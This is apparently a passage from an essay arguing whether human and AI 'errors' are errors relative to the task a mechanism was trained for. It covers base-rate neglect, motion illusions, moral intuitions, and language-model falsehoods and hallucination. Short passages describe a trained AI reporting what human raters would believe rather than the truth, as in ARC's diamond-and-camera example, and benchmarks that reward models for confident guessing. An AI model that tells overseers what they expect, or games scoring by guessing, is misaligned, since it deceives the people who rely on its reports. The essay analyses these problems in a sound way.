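| Counts of people, with percentages as well | 56%, and 64% in a repeat |
| The same, with four preliminary questions | 76% |
| Counts of people only | 72%, and 80% in a repeat |
| Counts of people, with a drawing to complete | 92% |

In the last version, students saw 100 squares that stood for 100 people. They circled the square of the person with the disease and filled in the squares of those who tested positive. Then they only had to count. The 92% includes two students who apparently forgot that the sick person would test positive too. With stricter scoring, the figure is 84%.

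The reworded problem was also clearer than the original, which didn't say how often the test detects the disease or that the person came from a random sample. Cosmides and Tooby therefore tried clearer versions that still asked for the probability of a single event, and students scored lower on these. The change to counts evidently caused much of the improvement, at least among these students.

The experiment doesn't show that 95% was an acceptable answer to the original problem. Suppose someone wants to multiply the binary numbers 11 and 11, and types 11 × 11 into the decimal calculator. In binary, 11 is three, so the answer should be nine, which is written 1001. The calculator shows 121. It has worked correctly, but 121 is the wrong answer to the binary problem. Similarly, a doctor who reasons well with counts may have an excuse for saying 95%, but the answer is still wrong, because about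 50 of every 51 patients who test positive are healthy.

The puzzle differs from the lion mainly because it has a correct answer, regardless of what evolution shaped the mind to do. It is more like a printed 6 shown to a recognizer trained on handwriting. If the wording is unfamiliar, the mechanism may not be at fault, but the belief is still false.

### Whether the puzzles have correct answers

Other defenders of human judgement go further and say that the textbook answer is the wrong standard. This is closer to the argument about the lion, because it disputes the standard for calling a response an error instead of excusing the mechanism that produced the response.

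In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments can't show people's basic capacity to reason to be faulty. His reason was that rules of good reasoning must rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions, because there is nothing else to test them against. The same intuitions are also the evidence for how people's basic capacity to reason works, so an accurate account of that capacity would match the rules. Experiments, he thought, could therefore reveal only slips, ignorance of mathematics or misunderstandings.

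Cohen based his argument on a comparison with grammar. A linguist can't discover that all native speakers of a language have its grammar wrong, although each of them sometimes garbles a sentence. The comparison is less convincing for probability, because the share of positive test results that come from healthy people doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions, and researchers can count it.

Gigerenzer (1991) instead drew on a disagreement among statisticians to argue that most of the so-called errors don't violate probability theory. On the frequentist view, a probability is how often something happens in a large class of cases, so the probability of a single event has no meaning. In a famous problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Samuels and colleagues report that 89% of people without training in statistics judged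 it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. If the probability of a single event has no meaning, there was no correct ranking for them to miss, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, call this position "normative agnosticism" and find it far too permissive. Under it, someone who gave a probability of 0.99 both to rain tomorrow and to no rain tomorrow would have made no mistake. They also point out that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most people would call that true, not meaningless, even if nobody can put a number on either probability.

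Kahneman and Tversky add that the mistakes don't always disappear when people estimate numbers of cases. In one experiment, they asked students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and the median answer was in the range 13–20. Another group estimated how many were feminist bank tellers, and the median was "more than 50". When a third group estimated both, 64% gave consistent answers. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that counts help mainly by letting people notice that one group contains the other. They explain the disease result in the same way and call the evolutionary account speculative.

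Another of their examples tests the evolutionary account more directly. Over 250 trials, people learned to diagnose imaginary patients from their symptoms, with immediate feedback. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, people estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease. They neglected the base rates of the two diseases, even though they had met the cases one by one, as a hunter meets successes and failures.

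Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he objected to the narrow standards Kahneman and Tversky used to diagnose errors, and to their explanations, which were too vague to rule anything out. He said they had misdescribed his criticism as simply the claim that counts make every illusion vanish. The objection to narrow standards has some force. For example, the answer of 2% assumes that the patient came from a random sample. A patient who went to the doctor because of symptoms would be more likely to be ill.

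The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) used a different kind of evidence in *Individual Differences in Reasoning*. On many of the puzzles, students who scored higher on tests of general ability were more likely to give the textbook answer, which would be odd if that answer were the experimenters' mistake. The pattern didn't hold for every puzzle, and the exceptions included some base-rate problems. The correlation may also arise because schools teach the same conventions for both kinds of test, so it is modest evidence for the textbook standard.

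Stanovich and West's other argument is stronger. Evolution favours mechanisms that spread genes, and these don't necessarily help a person reach their own goals or believe what is true. Showing that a way of thinking is an adaptation therefore doesn't show that its results are correct. An example from Cosmides and Tooby fits this point. Avoiding a tree that might conceal a predator can be the best policy even if there is no predator 95 times out of 100. An animal that avoided the tree because it believed a predator was there would do well, although its belief would nearly always be false.

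### Illusions as good estimates

A good mechanism can give a false result even on familiar kinds of input. For example, a faint pattern appears to move more slowly than a bold one moving at the same speed. *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explains this and several other illusions by assuming that the eye's measurements of motion contain random noise and that slow movements are more common than fast ones.

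In a simplified version with movement along one line, let m be the measured speed, N the variance of the noise, and V the variance of speeds in the world around an average of zero. If both follow bell-shaped curves, the best estimate of the speed is

m × V / (V + N).

The noise is small for a bold pattern. With m = 10, V = 9 and N = 1, the estimate is 10 × 9/10, or 9. The noise is greater for a faint pattern, and if N rises to 9, the estimate falls to 10 × 9/18, or 5. The estimate relies more on the fact that most things move slowly when the evidence is weaker.

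"Best" here means that this rule has the smallest average squared error over all the movements someone is likely to see. If this faint pattern really moves at 10, a rule that always trusted the measurement would get it right but would do worse overall. The estimate of 5 is still wrong by 5 in that case, because the pattern has an actual speed. The illusion can be called optimal because the rule that produces it is the best on average, even though this one result is wrong.

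The same distinction applies to a digit recognizer. Even the best possible rule will misread an 8 that looks exactly like most people's 6, and changing that answer would not improve the rule.

### Moral intuitions about unfamiliar cases

People disagree about whether some questions have a correct answer. Philosophers often test moral theories on invented cases. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by pressing a switch that drops another person from a footbridge onto the track, killing that person. Most readers have an immediate feeling about whether this would be wrong, although none of them has faced anything like it.

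The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues that people should distrust quick intuitions about unfamiliar problems. Butterfill's *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, a page of course notes, quotes Greene's definition of these as problems "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". Butterfill gives two reasons to suspect that philosophers' cases are often unfamiliar. Philosophers look for fine distinctions and extreme cases, which makes strange ones more likely. Quick mental processes also sacrifice accuracy for speed, so even experts' intuitions can fail in situations that look ordinary.

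Neither reason is decisive. The footbridge case is strange, but most people know what it is like to be betrayed, to be used for someone else's ends or to have no good option. Their intuitions may come from these familiar parts. To settle the matter, someone would have to identify the important parts and show that each is familiar and that combining them adds nothing new.

If moral intuition resembles people's intuitions about moving objects, it can be wrong, because a stone falls the same way whatever anyone expects. An unfamiliar moral case would then have a right answer, as the disease problem does, and people who lack the relevant experience might have an excuse for missing it.

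If moral intuition resembles a native speaker's sense of grammar, there is no independent standard by which it could be wrong. Butterfill says that, on any standard view, linguists couldn't discover that speakers' quick judgements systematically distort their language. This doesn't mean philosophers can simply trust their own reactions, since many linguists now think it's a mistake to rely on experts' intuitions. Butterfill suggests that a moral argument should use a judgement about a particular case only if careful experiments support that judgement.

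The comparison with grammar also allows for questions that have no answer. Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of a man who has promised to marry someone. Must both men keep the promise, or only one, or neither? People developed the practice of promising in a world where nobody could be copied. If that practice is all that makes a promise binding, the question may have no answer, just as the rule that gives the right digit for each picture of a digit gives no digit for a lion.

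Charlie Steiner defends a similar view of preferences in the essay *Goodhart*. For Steiner, an AI that learns people's preferences has to model people in some way, and different models can match in everyday situations but differ in strange ones. Such an AI could go wrong by pushing the world "into a regime where modeling humans as having preferences breaks down". Steiner also denies that a wonderful but indescribable future is hidden among the strange situations where the models differ. On this view, asking which model is right in those situations would be a mistake, because people's preferences don't extend that far.

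A critic can reply that people often find answers to questions nobody had faced before. When doctors first offered in vitro fertilisation, neither evolution nor custom had prepared anyone for it. People could still ask whether the parents had consented and whether the children would be healthy, and some early fears turned out to be unfounded. Familiar reasons may apply to an unfamiliar case, just as the ordinary meaning of "6" applies to a 6 in an unfamiliar typeface.

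Each side may be right about different cases, since a new medical treatment raises more familiar questions than a copied fiancé does. Even where no answer is correct, someone who is certain that only the original man must keep the promise is overconfident. Unlike the recognizer, people can also say that they don't know what to think.

### Seven years of bad luck

Language models are a different kind of case for the task-relative view. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Scott Alexander (2022) describes questions that simple language models answer correctly and more advanced ones get wrong. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a simple model answers that the mirror is broken, while an advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander supposes that the advanced model would call this a superstition if asked directly whether it is true, so ignorance doesn't seem to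 be the problem.

Alexander says that "the AI didn't err" and that the user erred by expecting true statements from a system trained to predict how texts continue. Many texts that mention a broken mirror go on to mention bad luck, so the AI's answer was a good prediction.

A small calculation shows how far prediction and truth can come apart. Suppose that 70% of the relevant passages in the training texts continue with the superstition and 30% with a plain statement about broken glass. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the superstition. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual continuation, the average is

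−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q).

The average loss is smallest, about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave the superstition a probability of 0.1 would have an average loss of about 1.64, so training would push it back towards the superstition.

The question of what happens if you break a mirror falls within a language model's training task, whereas the lion falls outside the digit recognizer's. The model's training task also favours the false answer, that you will have bad luck. If predicting text is the only standard, that answer is correct rather than just excusable.

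That defence works better for the model's probabilities than for the answer on the screen. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a further step chooses a word and prints it. A probability of 0.7 for the superstition may describe the texts exactly. But the training task doesn't include printing the most likely continuation as a reply to someone's question, which is a use that people added.

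The answer also has a clearer meaning than the label "6", which people can interpret in several ways. "You get seven years of bad luck" is an English sentence, and it is false. A defender can hardly deny that, and would do better to reply that producing a false sentence isn't always an error. An actor who speaks the line on stage has made no mistake, and a language model hasn't either if a novelist asked it for something a superstitious character might say. But the same sentence is a bad answer if someone asks a chatbot for facts.

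### Training a model to tell the truth

Companies now train chatbots further after they have learned to predict text, for example by rewarding answers that people rate as good, and sell them as assistants that answer questions. If either the later training or this use makes truth part of the task, the answer about the mirror is an error even on the task-relative view.

Alexander doubts that examples alone can make truth part of the task. Suppose trainers mark the superstition about mirrors and the rhyme about stepping on a crack as wrong, and reward the reply that nothing happens and anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. A model could learn to give that reply to everything, including a question about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples would rule this out, but other rules would still fit the examples.

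One of those rules is to say whatever the raters believe. As long as the raters make no mistakes, this rule gives the same answers as telling the truth. If they mark even one false answer as right, the rule fits their ratings better than telling the truth does. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. People reward the AI when the camera shows that the diamond is still there. If a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, they still reward the AI.

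The centre wants to train a second part of the system to report what the first part has computed about the diamond. The second part may instead learn to report what a person watching the camera would think. One proposed remedy is to add thefts that fool the watchers to the training data. Someone who knows the truth would stage these thefts and mark the answers correctly. But a very capable system might find tricks that this person would never think of, and in those cases the two kinds of report could differ without anyone noticing.

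This makes training harder, but it also helps to identify the standard for a correct answer. If the ratings defined correctness, a model that repeated a rater's false belief would have answered correctly. Nobody who wants a truthful assistant would accept that, including the rater, who would change the rating on learning the facts. The ratings are evidence of what people want from the model, just as the digit labels are evidence of what somebody wrote.

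### Why language models guess

A model's first training can help explain its mistakes even after the task has changed. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) recommends studying language models through the problem they were trained to solve. It predicted that a model trained on likely text would do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference, such as decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

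McCoy and colleagues use the training problem to explain these failures, but they still treat them as failures. A coded message has one correct decoding, even when the decoded sentence is unusual. Similarly, the evolutionary explanation of base-rate neglect can be right about where an answer came from without making the answer correct.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the same kind of explanation for invented facts, such as a false birthday for a real person. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out one that it has rarely or never seen. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training texts appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

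"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' continued guessing to later training and testing. Most of the widely used tests it examines give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

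Their remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in advance. With a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t).

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a random guess at a birthday scores about −2.99 on average. The rule is similar to the one that sends an uncertain digit to a clerk, since both make declining better than a guess that is likely to be wrong.

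The scoring rule can change how two models compare. Suppose each answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, the first gives 200 wrong answers and the second gives 20, and both decline to answer the rest. A test that gives one point for each correct answer scores both models at 600. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the first model scores 400 and the second 580.

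Neither score shows why a model gave a wrong answer. Some wrong answers may be guesses, and others may come from false statements learned from its training texts. In both cases, the model could have produced a better answer. A digit recognizer without a reject option has no correct output for a lion, but a language model can output "I don't know" in reply to any question. Even when a question has no ordinary answer, such as "When is the present King of France's birthday?", it can reply that France has no king.
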